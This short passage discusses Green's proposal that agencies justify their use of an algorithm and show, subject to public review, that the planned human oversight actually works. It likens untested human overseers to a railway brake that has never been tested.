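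Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review both before the agency adopts the algorithm. People could still supervise it and keep the stop button. The disagreement is about whether a developer may count on an overseer before anyone has tested what overseers can do. Railway assessors wouldn't accept instructions for using a brake as a substitute for testing it, and there is no obvious reason to be more lenient about a human overseer who is supposed to do the same job.
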